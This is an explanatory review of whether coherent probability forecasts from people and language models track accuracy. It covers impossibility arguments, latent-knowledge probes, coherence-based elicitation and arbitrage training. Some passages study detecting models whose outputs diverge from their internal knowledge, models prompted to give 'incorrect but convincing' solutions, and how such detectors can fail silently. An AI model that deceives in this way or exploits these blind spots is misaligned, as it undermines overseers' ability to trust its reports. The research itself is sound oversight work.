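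Collins and colleagues also reanalysed a task in which 2,858 people used given statistics to calculate the probabilities of genes in two species of turtle. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38 percent. But the correct answers followed from the statistics by Bayes' rule, so the task was mostly to make the answers coherent with those statistics. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts that depend on knowledge of the world.

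Four people in the turtle task answered 50 percent to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. With very strong weighting, the results for one version of the task became slightly worse as the group grew from 25 people to 100, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these four. Karvetski and colleagues found a similar problem on the general knowledge questions, where people used 50 percent to mean "I don't know". They got better results when they calculated the weights without the negation rule, which such answers always satisfy.

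We can also test the coherence of people known to be accurate. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and students. The superforecasters matched or beat the others on every kind of test, including coherence. But they were also more intelligent and more motivated than the average forecaster, so general ability could explain both coherence and accuracy in people too. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a forecasting tournament.

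Coherence and intelligence both predict accuracy, but past accuracy consistently predicts it better than anything else, according to *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021). The survey of economists described earlier found no correlation between coherence and accuracy, which is a further reason for caution about relying on coherence. Overall, coherence and accuracy do seem to be connected in people, but how strongly depends heavily on the task.

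### When every forecaster is nearly coherent

Coherence is less useful for comparing forecasters who are all nearly coherent, because their coherence scores hardly differ even when their knowledge differs greatly. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, if the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score is 0.62 among a varied group of forecasters, it falls to about 0.25 in a group whose incoherence varies only a third as much, assuming the underlying relation stays the same.

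Small differences in coherence are also harder to measure. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the noise from rewording was twice as large as the persistent residual. If two models are this coherent, one may score better on a single test only because of how the questions were worded. Potash could not reliably distinguish GPT from Opus, even with 90 puzzles.

Slight incoherence also proves only a small amount of error. If forecasts need corrections of at most 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, the guaranteed improvement in their Brier score is at most 0.000004. The Brier scores of the best and worst models in Andrews and Sarkar's test differed by 0.019.

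Small amounts of incoherence can be informative if they reflect a larger problem, such as careless reasoning. FutureSearch's agents differed only modestly in coherence. The most coherent needed corrections averaging 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least coherent needed 2.04. Yet their ranking by coherence was similar to their ranking by accuracy. FutureSearch argues that once an agent's individual forecasts are reasonable, coherence is most of what remains to get right. That seems too strong, because two agents can both make reasonable, coherent forecasts and still disagree about how likely a war is.

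### From questions with answers to questions without

Every correlation in these studies comes from questions whose answers the researchers knew. If we use coherence as a guide to accuracy on other questions, we assume that the same relation holds there. Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that their results could extend to smarter forecasters and longer time horizons.

The assumption is plausible if accuracy on both kinds of question comes from careful reasoning. It is less plausible if accuracy depends mainly on knowledge that only one kind requires. Election forecasters can learn from hundreds of past elections how often the poll leader loses, but nobody has a similar record for the effects of a new technology in 2100. A careful forecaster could still give coherent answers about 2100, but the accuracy of those answers would depend on starting assumptions that may never have been tested.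 If those assumptions vary a lot between forecasters and are unrelated to how carefully they reason, the correlation could disappear.

Some results suggest that the relation between coherence and accuracy doesn't transfer easily. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the correlation for negation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another from the same summer. Collins and colleagues found that coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on another. Consistency with the product rule is more promising, since it tracked accuracy on both of Paleka and colleagues' question sets. Potash's puzzles provide some evidence about hidden causes, but they supply the relevant base rates, at least in words, and a real investigator would often have to guess them.

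Researchers can partly test the assumption by checking whether the correlation holds as questions take longer to resolve. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028, which will allow such a test over several years. If the correlation were equally strong for questions that take one month, one year and four years to resolve, it would be more reasonable to rely on it for questions that take ten years. Even this partial test is impossible for questions about the effects of actions that nobody took.

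## Does a coherent but wrong model pass every test?

A model can be coherent but badly wrong about the world and still pass every test that uses only its forecasts and the logical relations between the questions. These tests can't distinguish it from a model that is right.

### The mirror forecaster

Suppose an expert gives a 90 percent chance of rain in Boston tomorrow, 80 percent in New York and 75 percent in both. These forecasts determine the probability of each of the four combinations of rain and dry weather in the two cities. A second forecaster, the mirror, takes the expert's probabilities and swaps rain and dry weather in both cities. For example, the mirror gives "dry in both" the 75 percent that the expert gives to "rain in both".

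| Tomorrow's weather | Expert | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in both cities | 75% | 5% |
| Rain only in Boston | 15% | 5% |
| Rain only in New York | 5% | 15% |
| Dry in both cities | 5% | 75% |

The mirror therefore gives 10 percent to rain in Boston, 20 percent to rain in New York and 5 percent to rain in both. Each column of the table is a probability distribution, so both forecasters are coherent and nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against either. The mirror also passes the product rule test, which the forecaster who always answers 50 percent fails. The mirror gives New York a 50 percent chance of rain if it rains in Boston, and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which matches the 5 percent it gives to rain in both.

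If it rains in both cities, the expert's Brier score on the three forecasts is 0.04 and the mirror's is 0.78. For each city, the two forecasters are on opposite sides of 50 percent, so exactly one of them leans the right way. They agree only on questions that the swap doesn't affect, such as whether exactly one city will get rain, which both put at 20 percent.

Simply subtracting each of the expert's three forecasts from 100 percent would fail, because it gives 10, 20 and 25 percent, and rain in both cities can't be more likely than rain in Boston. The mirror passes because it reverses the facts first and then derives everything else from them. The same method produces a mirror of any coherent forecaster, for any number of facts.

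### Why no test can catch it

A test that uses only the forecasts and the logical relations between the questions must never reject a forecaster who gives the true probabilities.

1. The mirror's forecasts are coherent, so some probability distribution produces them.
2. Imagine a world where that distribution gives the true probabilities. The mirror's forecasts are exactly right there, so the test must pass them.
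3. In our world, the forecasts are the same and so are the logical relations. The test therefore has the same inputs and must give the same result.
4. The mirror passes in our world too, however wrong it is.

This argument works for every coherent list of forecasts and for every test of this kind, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

A test can avoid this conclusion by rejecting some coherent forecasts, but it will then reject forecasters who would be right in some possible world. The evaluator needs to know something about our world to justify that. For example, someone with Boston's weather records could reasonably distrust a forecaster who gives every day a 10 percent chance of rain. New evidence can also expose the mirror, as the drift in the bridge forecasts showed.

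Coherence rules out mistakes about logic and arithmetic, so a coherent model can be wrong only about questions that logic leaves open. But these include almost everything people want forecasts for.

### More ordinary mistakes

Few real forecasters get everything backwards, but more ordinary mistakes also pass coherence checks. The simplest is dogmatism, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by 150 percent.

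A forecaster can also reason correctly from a false theory. Suppose someone believes that a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing tails after heads, and the same chance of landing heads after tails. They give 20 percent to two heads in a row, 30 percent to heads then tails, 30 percent to tails then heads and 20 percent to two tails. These add up to 100 percent, and the forecast for each toss on its own is correctly 50 percent. The error appears only in the combinations, each of which should get 25 percent. No coherence check can detect it, because a machine could toss coins with these probabilities.

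A third possibility is a model that predicts what people believe instead of what is true. Suppose 70 percent of people hold one set of beliefs, 30 percent hold another, and neither set contradicts itself. If the model gives each claim a probability equal to the share of people who believe it, its answers are coherent because they average two possible descriptions of the world. Real people contradict themselves, so a model of popular opinion may fail some checks, but a model of one person with false but consistent beliefs would pass them.

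This third kind of model is especially hard to notice because it would do well on questions that most people get right, which are the easiest for evaluators to score. Its errors would appear on questions that people get wrong, and it may be that nobody knows the correct answers to those.

### A coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated

Asking a model how reliable its own forecasts are doesn't help an evaluator. The statistician Philip Dawid showed why in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). If a forecaster gives a chance of rain every day and then learns whether it rained, coherence requires it to be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

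Take the days when it forecasts 70 percent, and define each day's error as the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus 0.7.

1. The forecaster expects an average error of zero on each of these days, whatever happened earlier. Otherwise it would have given a different forecast.
2. In its view, the errors are therefore uncorrelated, because past errors don't help to predict the next one.
3. Each error has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 46 percentage points. The average of n uncorrelated errors has a standard deviation of 46/√n points, which is 4.6 points after 100 days and about half a point after 10,000.
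4. As the number of days grows, the average error shrinks towards zero, so the forecaster is certain that the share of rainy days will approach 70 percent.

The result also holds for any set of days chosen using only information available before the outcome, such as Mondays or days after a storm.

The mirror model must assign as high a probability to being well calibrated as the expert does. If an evaluator asks it what share of the claims it rated at 10 percent are true, the coherent answer is 10 percent. This question is another coherence check, so the answer adds no information beyond the forecasts.

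A coherent forecaster's certainty that it is calibrated can be misplaced. If it rains on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50 percent, every low forecast is followed by rain and every high one by dry weather, so no forecaster could be calibrated. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no method of giving one definite forecast a day is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes.

Without feedback, even the forecaster should be less confident in its own calibration. Suppose it gives 70 percent to each of 100 claims about the year 2100, all of which depend on the same theory. It expects 70 of them to be true on average, but if the claims are either all true or all false, it should also be certain that the actual number will be 0 or 100.

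### How much should a pass count?

A pass can still be evidence of accuracy if bad forecasters pass less often than good ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90 percent of good forecasters and 60 percent of bad ones pass a test. Out of 100 good and 100 bad forecasters:

- 90 good and 60 bad ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a forecaster is good from 50 to 60 percent.
- 10 good and 40 bad ones fail, so a failure lowers it to 20 percent.

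A failure is stronger evidence than a pass here, because bad forecasters are four times as likely as good ones to fail, while good forecasters are only one and a half times as likely as bad ones to pass.

Repeating the test helps only up to a point. Suppose 80 of the good forecasters and 20 of the bad ones are fully coherent and pass every test, while the others pass each test half the time at random. This gives the same pass rates on the first test.

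| Tests passed | Good forecasters left | Bad forecasters left | Chance of being good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 2 | 85 | 40 | 68% |
| 5 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 78% |
| Any number | At least 80 | At least 20 | Below 80% |

The tests gradually remove the careless forecasters, but they never remove the 20 bad ones who are fully coherent. If all 200 forecasters, good and bad, were fully coherent, they would all pass, and the chance that one who passed is good would stay at 50 percent.

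Nobody knows the pass rates for questions about hidden causes or the distant future. The studies of short-range forecasts suggest that more coherent models are usually more accurate on those forecasts, so a pass should be some evidence of accuracy when we compare ordinary models on similar questions. It should be weaker evidence if developers trained a model specifically to be coherent, because that training could help it pass without making it better informed.

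### When does agreement support the truth?

Philosophers have long debated whether beliefs that fit together are more likely to be true. They usually take "fit together" to mean that the beliefs support each other, which is a stronger condition than coherence in de Finetti's sense. In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. We might trust none of them alone, but their agreement would be hard to explain if the story were false.

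Suppose one of ten people committed a theft, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the thief 40 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If the witness names a suspect, the chance that the suspect is guilty rises from 10 to 40 percent.

Suppose a second, independent witness names the same suspect. Two witnesses would both name a guilty suspect with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Each would name a given innocent suspect with probability 0.6/9 = 1/15, so both would with probability 1/225. Multiplying by the initial chances of guilt and innocence gives 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 and 0.9 × 1/225 = 0.004, so the probability that the suspect is guilty is now 0.016/0.020, or 80 percent.

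| Who names the suspect | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|
| One witness | 40% |
| Two independent witnesses | 80% |
| Three independent witnesses | 96% |
| Two witnesses, the second copying the first half the time | 47% |
| Two witnesses, the second always copying the first | 40% |
| Any number of witnesses who guess at random | 10% |

The last row is a problem for Laurence BonJour's 1985 argument that agreement could support a story even if the witnesses had no credibility of their own. If we know that their reports have no connection with the truth, their agreement is no evidence for the story.

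Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no general measure of how well reports fit together always ranks the more probable set higher, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable and other relevant factors are held equal. The two proofs use slightly different conditions.

A model's answers to related questions are not independent. Asking in separate conversations stops the model from copying its earlier answers, but all the answers still come from the same training, so a false theory learned there can affect every one. Potash's puzzles showed how large such shared errors can be. Agreement between different models is probably better evidence, but models trained on much of the same text are not fully independent either.

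### Looking for truth inside a model

Some researchers have tried to use coherence to find out what a language model knows, even if it writes something else. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
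2. Run both through the model and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each statement.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes only from the last word.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns the remaining numbers into a probability that the statement is true. The training uses no correct answers and only tries to make the following loss small:

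loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part is the negation rule. The second part penalises indecision, since a probe that always gave 50 percent would otherwise be perfect.

Burns and colleagues expected the probe to find truth because they thought few other features inside a model would obey the negation rule. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2 percent of the time after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7 percent of the time. When the researchers put absurd answers to other questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The absurdity may not have caused the drop, because correct answers in the prompt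 had a similar effect.

The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of statements is the true one. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the better labeling, but they also suggested a way to choose without them. If two statements are in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so whichever group contains that claim is the false one. This check would detect a probe that had only swapped the labels "true" and "false", but not the mirror, which reverses the facts and still correctly labels such combined claims false.

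Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first part of the loss is (h − h)² = 0. The second part is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that only detects whether the number of letters is even therefore gets a perfect score.

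They also proved that a probe's answers to any chosen set of questions can be changed without changing a slightly corrected version of its loss. However, these proofs show only that such probes exist. Training might not find them, and a simple probe might not be able to produce those answers. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the model's activations.

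Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the trained probes detect. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic version, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. They note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

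The negation rule also seemed to contribute little. A standard statistical method that ignores the rule and finds the largest differences between the paired statements gave similar answers.

Adding more rules might exclude the random words, but it probably wouldn't exclude the beliefs of other people. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict text, and those beliefs can satisfy the same rules as knowledge. Burns has replied that there may be only a few features that satisfy the rules, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

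### Why a related method works better

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that maximises:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The probabilities come from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been further trained as an assistant. The constant α sets how much these probabilities count relative to the contradictions.

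One of their examples shows what logical consistency and the model's predictions each contribute. It has four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, and the reverse of each. Logical consistency requires only that each claim and its reverse get different labels, which leaves four possible labellings. The model's predictions favour labelling honesty and correct code the same way, which leaves two, the sensible answer and its mirror image. Logic can't distinguish between these two, but the model gives the sensible one a higher probability because of what it has learned about the word "harmless".

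The table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on these labels with that of Llama models trained on correct labels (for the first two tasks) or on one person's judgment per example (for the third).

| Task | Labels from the search | Correct or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
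| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues credit the success mainly to the predictions. Removing the logical rules made results only moderately worse on the misconceptions, but the rules were essential for the choice between replies, because without them the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

These results don't contradict the impossibility argument, because the method uses a pretrained model as well as forecasts and logical relations. The model has learned from human writing, much of which is true, and people who write about the world have usually had some contact with it. If we trained a model on text with every fact reversed, the same search would tend to find the mirror's answers.

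*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of why such methods work. It uses "coherence" to mean the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, which differs from de Finetti's sense. In a simplified version of the paper's example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and four other combinations of sauces are each used by 17.5 percent. Mayonnaise on both is the most "coherent" pair of answers, even though mustard is more common on burgers, at 35 percent. In de Finetti's sense, coherence is a property of the probabilities, which are coherent here, and it does not single out a pair of answers.

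For methods that also use some labelled examples, Qiu and colleagues proved that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the starting model is as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. The proof therefore takes it as given that the model's starting assumptions are close to the truth, which is what an evaluator of unresolvable questions would most like to know. They also caution that the best guaranteed minimum doesn't always give the best results in practice.

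Their experiments give some support to the idea that lies fit together badly. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to groups of related maths problems, and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model assigned higher probabilities to the false solutions when it scored each one separately. But honest solutions made each other more predictable than false ones did, and a measure of this effect separated the two better than the individual probabilities did. The false solutions only had to be convincing, though, and a liar who worked everything out from one false theory might be harder to detect.

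### Where the assumption fails

The method can't find an idea that the pretrained model doesn't already connect with the question. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Pretraining had given the model no information about this rule, so the method did no better than guessing.

A more worrying possibility is that the search finds what people commonly believe instead of the truth. The 90.9 percent on common misconceptions is evidence against this. But researchers already know about those misconceptions, so the model's training data probably included corrections of them too. There may be no corrections in the data for a question that nearly everyone gets wrong.

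Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on harder data. One of these methods repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it. It takes less compute than internal coherence maximization, which they didn't test, and earlier work had found the two about equally accurate. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

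The methods also had trouble identifying questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements about what society ought to do. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and score the political statements near the middle, but every method that worked without correct answers for the task was about as confident about the politics as about the maths.

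Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that a method could fail silently on the tasks it is meant for, such as detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

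## Does making a model more coherent make it more accurate?

By the dominance theorem, moving incoherent forecasts on a group of linked questions to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their total squared error. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repairs incoherence in its own answers, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the group's total error, while we usually care about just one of the questions.

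### Which question gains?

Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80 percent chance and no rain a 40 percent chance. The second forecast implies a 60 percent chance of rain, so the nearest coherent forecast for rain is the average, 70 percent. If it rains, this correction lowers the total squared error from 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but raises the error on the rain forecast from 0.04 to 0.09.

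Let g be the amount by which the two forecasts miss 100 percent. After the repair, both questions have the same squared error:

repaired error = average of the two original errors − g²/4

Here that is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The forecast for rain therefore gets worse whenever the squared error on the negation was larger by more than g²/2. Repairing the forecasts averages two estimates of the chance of rain, which helps if they are about equally good and can hurt if one is much worse. Evaluators often write the linked question only for the test, and if its wording is awkward, the model may well forecast it less accurately than the original.

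The guaranteed gain is also tiny when the forecasts are nearly coherent, so a slight difference in quality between the two forecasts can outweigh it.

### A forecaster that bets against itself

Paleka and colleagues call their system ArbitrageForecaster. It wraps around an ordinary model, in this case GPT-4o-mini, and answers a question in four steps:

1. A language model writes a linked question, such as the negation.
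2. The system asks GPT-4o-mini for a forecast on each question separately.
3. It calculates the coherent prices to which a bettor in the logarithmic market would move these forecasts to make the largest guaranteed profit.
4. It returns the new forecast for the original question and discards the other.

The answers can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives 50 percent to a question, 60 percent to a paraphrase of it, and 70 percent to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines the first two forecasts to answer the original question, which gives about 55 percent, and the last two to answer the first paraphrase, which gives about 65 percent. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the system to its own output, up to four times. They proved that if the forecasts converge to values strictly between 0 and 100 percent, the guaranteed profit shrinks to zero, provided the same question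 always produces the same linked questions.

Repeating the repair is expensive. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. The estimated cost per question was about 2 cents for one round and $2,500 for four, so the experiments used only a few of the checks.

The table shows results on questions written from news articles. Each column after the first two is for a different repair, applied four times. The rows give the average profit in the logarithmic market for some of the checks, then the Brier score.

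| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Product rule | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
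| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved coherence on the check it was built for. The negation repair reduced violations of the negation rule by a factor of nine, but it made the forecaster less accurate and less coherent overall. After one round, the Brier score had already risen to 0.204. If the repair had taken a plain average of the probabilities, the formula above would imply that GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for the negated questions had a Brier score of at least 0.223, clearly worse than its 0.185 on the original questions. The repair actually averages log-odds, so the 0.223 figure is only a rough estimate.

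The negation repair worsened all five checks that include a forecast for an "and" question and improved the other five. This may be because the model underestimates the probability of complicated negations such as "it is not the case that both will happen," which would make the repair push the "and" forecasts too high.

The paraphrase and total probability repairs did better. Both slightly improved the Brier score, and the total probability repair also improved results on all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues expected this repair to help because it adjusts a forecast for information about related events, but they don't regard the results as clear evidence. The improvement may have little to do with coherence. The paraphrase repair averages answers to differently worded versions of the same question, which removes some random variation. An evaluator could test whether the probability rules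 add anything by comparing these repairs with an average of the same number of ordinary answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest another comparison, with a model that considers the related questions in its written reasoning before it answers.

### Training with a betting penalty

Another approach is to train the model itself to be coherent. Dragonevskiy did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by adding a bettor's profit to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

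loss = error on factual questions + λ × arbitrage profit

The bettor could bet on a statement against its negation or on the same statement in two question formats. The weight on the profit, λ, was 1 in the first experiment. Dragonevskiy trained four copies with this penalty and four control copies on the facts alone, then tested all eight on new material. The tests included chain questions, which ask what follows from a series of comparisons such as "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C."

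A second experiment added anchor questions, which are statements whose truth was known. Whenever the bettor used one, the loss also included the squared error of the model's forecast for it. The table shows the results of both experiments, with profits now measured by the linear program.

| Training | Runs | Profit on negations | Profit across formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
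| None | – | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| First experiment, facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| First experiment, with penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Second experiment, with penalty and anchors | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated incoherence on negations, but two of the four runs stopped tracking the truth and did no better than guessing on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found that this happened in two ways. The model either gave 50 percent to everything or made extreme forecasts that agreed with each other but were no longer related to the facts.

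A coherence penalty is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 100 percent, because a bettor can't make a guaranteed profit from them. If the statement is true, the penalty is therefore zero for giving it 100 percent and its negation 0 percent, but also for giving both 50 percent, or the statement 0 percent and its negation 100 percent. An anchor to the true answer distinguishes these pairs, since the squared error on the statement is 0 for the first, 0.25 for the second and 1 for the third.

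The penalty doesn't always reduce accuracy. In one of the four runs, the model got 85.5 percent of the facts and 97.5 percent of the chains right, about the same as in the control runs, while its profit on negations fell to 0.006.

With the anchors, eight of the ten runs were stable, and a ninth narrowly missed Dragonevskiy's standard, with 84.0 percent of chains correct instead of 85. The anchors may not be the only reason for this stability, though. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also saved each model every 200 steps and kept the version that scored best on a mixture of accuracy and coherence, which could have excluded some collapsed versions. The penalty was also smaller, with λ at 0.3, but four more runs with anchors and the full penalty averaged 95.1 percent on the chains, so the smaller penalty probably isn't the main reason.

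The second experiment doesn't show that coherence made the model more accurate. The model's fact accuracy was 84.8 percent, against 83.2 percent for the control, but the results of individual runs typically varied by about 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A fairer reading is that the model became far more coherent with no clear loss of accuracy.

### What did the penalty contribute?

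Dragonevskiy also trained copies with the anchors but no betting penalty. On negations, the profit was 0.118 with the anchors alone, compared with 0.282 for the control and 0.0015 with both the anchors and the penalty. The anchors therefore account for some of the improvement, which makes sense because a model that learns that a statement is true and its negation false will also satisfy the negation rule. Across formats, the anchors alone didn't help. The profit was 0.137, slightly higher than the control's 0.116, so the reduction to 0.041 with both came from the penalty.

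An alternative that takes less compute is to move the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones without training the model. This raised the share of correct answers on negations from 52.7 to 61.2 percent, but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs of answers that should have been equal.

That decline is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a lower squared error but not more forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 55 percent in one format and 30 percent in another. The repair changes both to 42.5 percent. The total squared error falls from 0.69 to 0.66, but the number of correct answers falls from one to zero.

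### Larger and different models

Results were weaker with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit across formats only halved, from 0.059 to 0.030. One of four runs collapsed, with 51.3 percent of facts correct, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy then tried a smaller penalty in two runs and a stronger anchor in two others. All four were stable, with 76 to 80 percent of facts correct. Two runs are too few to establish how reliable each setting is, but the results suggest that the right balance depends on the model, and finding it takes questions with known answers.

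Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, gave a better result. Five of six runs were stable, and the profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. Fact accuracy was 82.2 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for the control.

These experiments all used small models to answer simple factual questions, such as which of two mountains is higher. They don't test whether the same training would help with forecasts about politics or technology.

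In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou use a similar method called reinforcement learning from exploitation. It penalises a model when a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from its answers to four types of linked questions. Compared with training on the Brier score, which requires knowing the correct answers, the betting penalty produced more coherent models, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. This is good evidence that penalising incoherence reduces it, but not that it makes models more accurate, because the comparison measured only coherence.

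### Does greater accuracy bring coherence?

A model can also become more accurate without becoming more coherent. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55 to 83 percent, but it also raised the profit on negations from 0.237 to 0.282. The model learned many correct answers without learning to give matching answers to their negations.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed effect in real forecasting. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, such as which country would host the 2025 UN climate summit, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For the news questions, they rewarded the model for the right answer and for a good Brier score. The reward did not compare the model's answers across linked questions.

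The trained model was more accurate and better calibrated on later events. It also had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the researchers' own test questions. The researchers then gave the trained model Paleka and colleagues' linked questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average profit in the logarithmic market.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
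|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Implication | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Or in two parts | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| And with or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| Total probability | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Product rule | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| Longer product | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
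| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

By the frequentist measure, the overall improvement was only 4 percent. (The paper's main text gives 44 and 19 percent for the two measures, but the results for the individual checks average to 15 and 4.) Training on outcomes therefore made the model somewhat more coherent overall, but considerably less coherent on the simplest check. A bettor could make a profit of 0.063 if the model gave about 62 percent to both an event and its negation.

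Calibration can also improve while some measures of coherence barely change or get worse. Matta and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to reason step by step, which reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average deviation from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144. But its sensitivity to rewording barely changed, falling from 0.498 to 0.488. They also compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had trained further on human preferences. Nvidia's version was slightly better calibrated, but its deviation from the product rule was 15 percent larger, and its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each test used only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

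### When the score becomes the target

Training a model on a coherence score makes the score weaker evidence of accuracy. Among models not trained on the score, a good score is informative because careful, capable models tend to be both coherent and accurate. After training on the score, a good result may instead reflect the training. Paleka and colleagues warn of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

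In the earlier hypothetical test, 90 percent of good forecasters and 60 percent of bad ones passed, so a pass raised the chance that a forecaster is good from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose developers train all the forecasters on the test, and 99 percent of the good ones and 95 percent of the bad ones pass. A pass then raises the chance only from 50 to 51 percent. The forecasters' answers have become more coherent, but the test is now almost useless for deciding which forecasters to trust.

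The same can happen without training. If a developer tries many prompts or saved versions of a model and keeps the one with the best coherence score, that score is no longer independent evidence about the chosen version. Andrews recommends using such penalties for measurement and to support other training goals, and explicitly rejects using them as the only objective.

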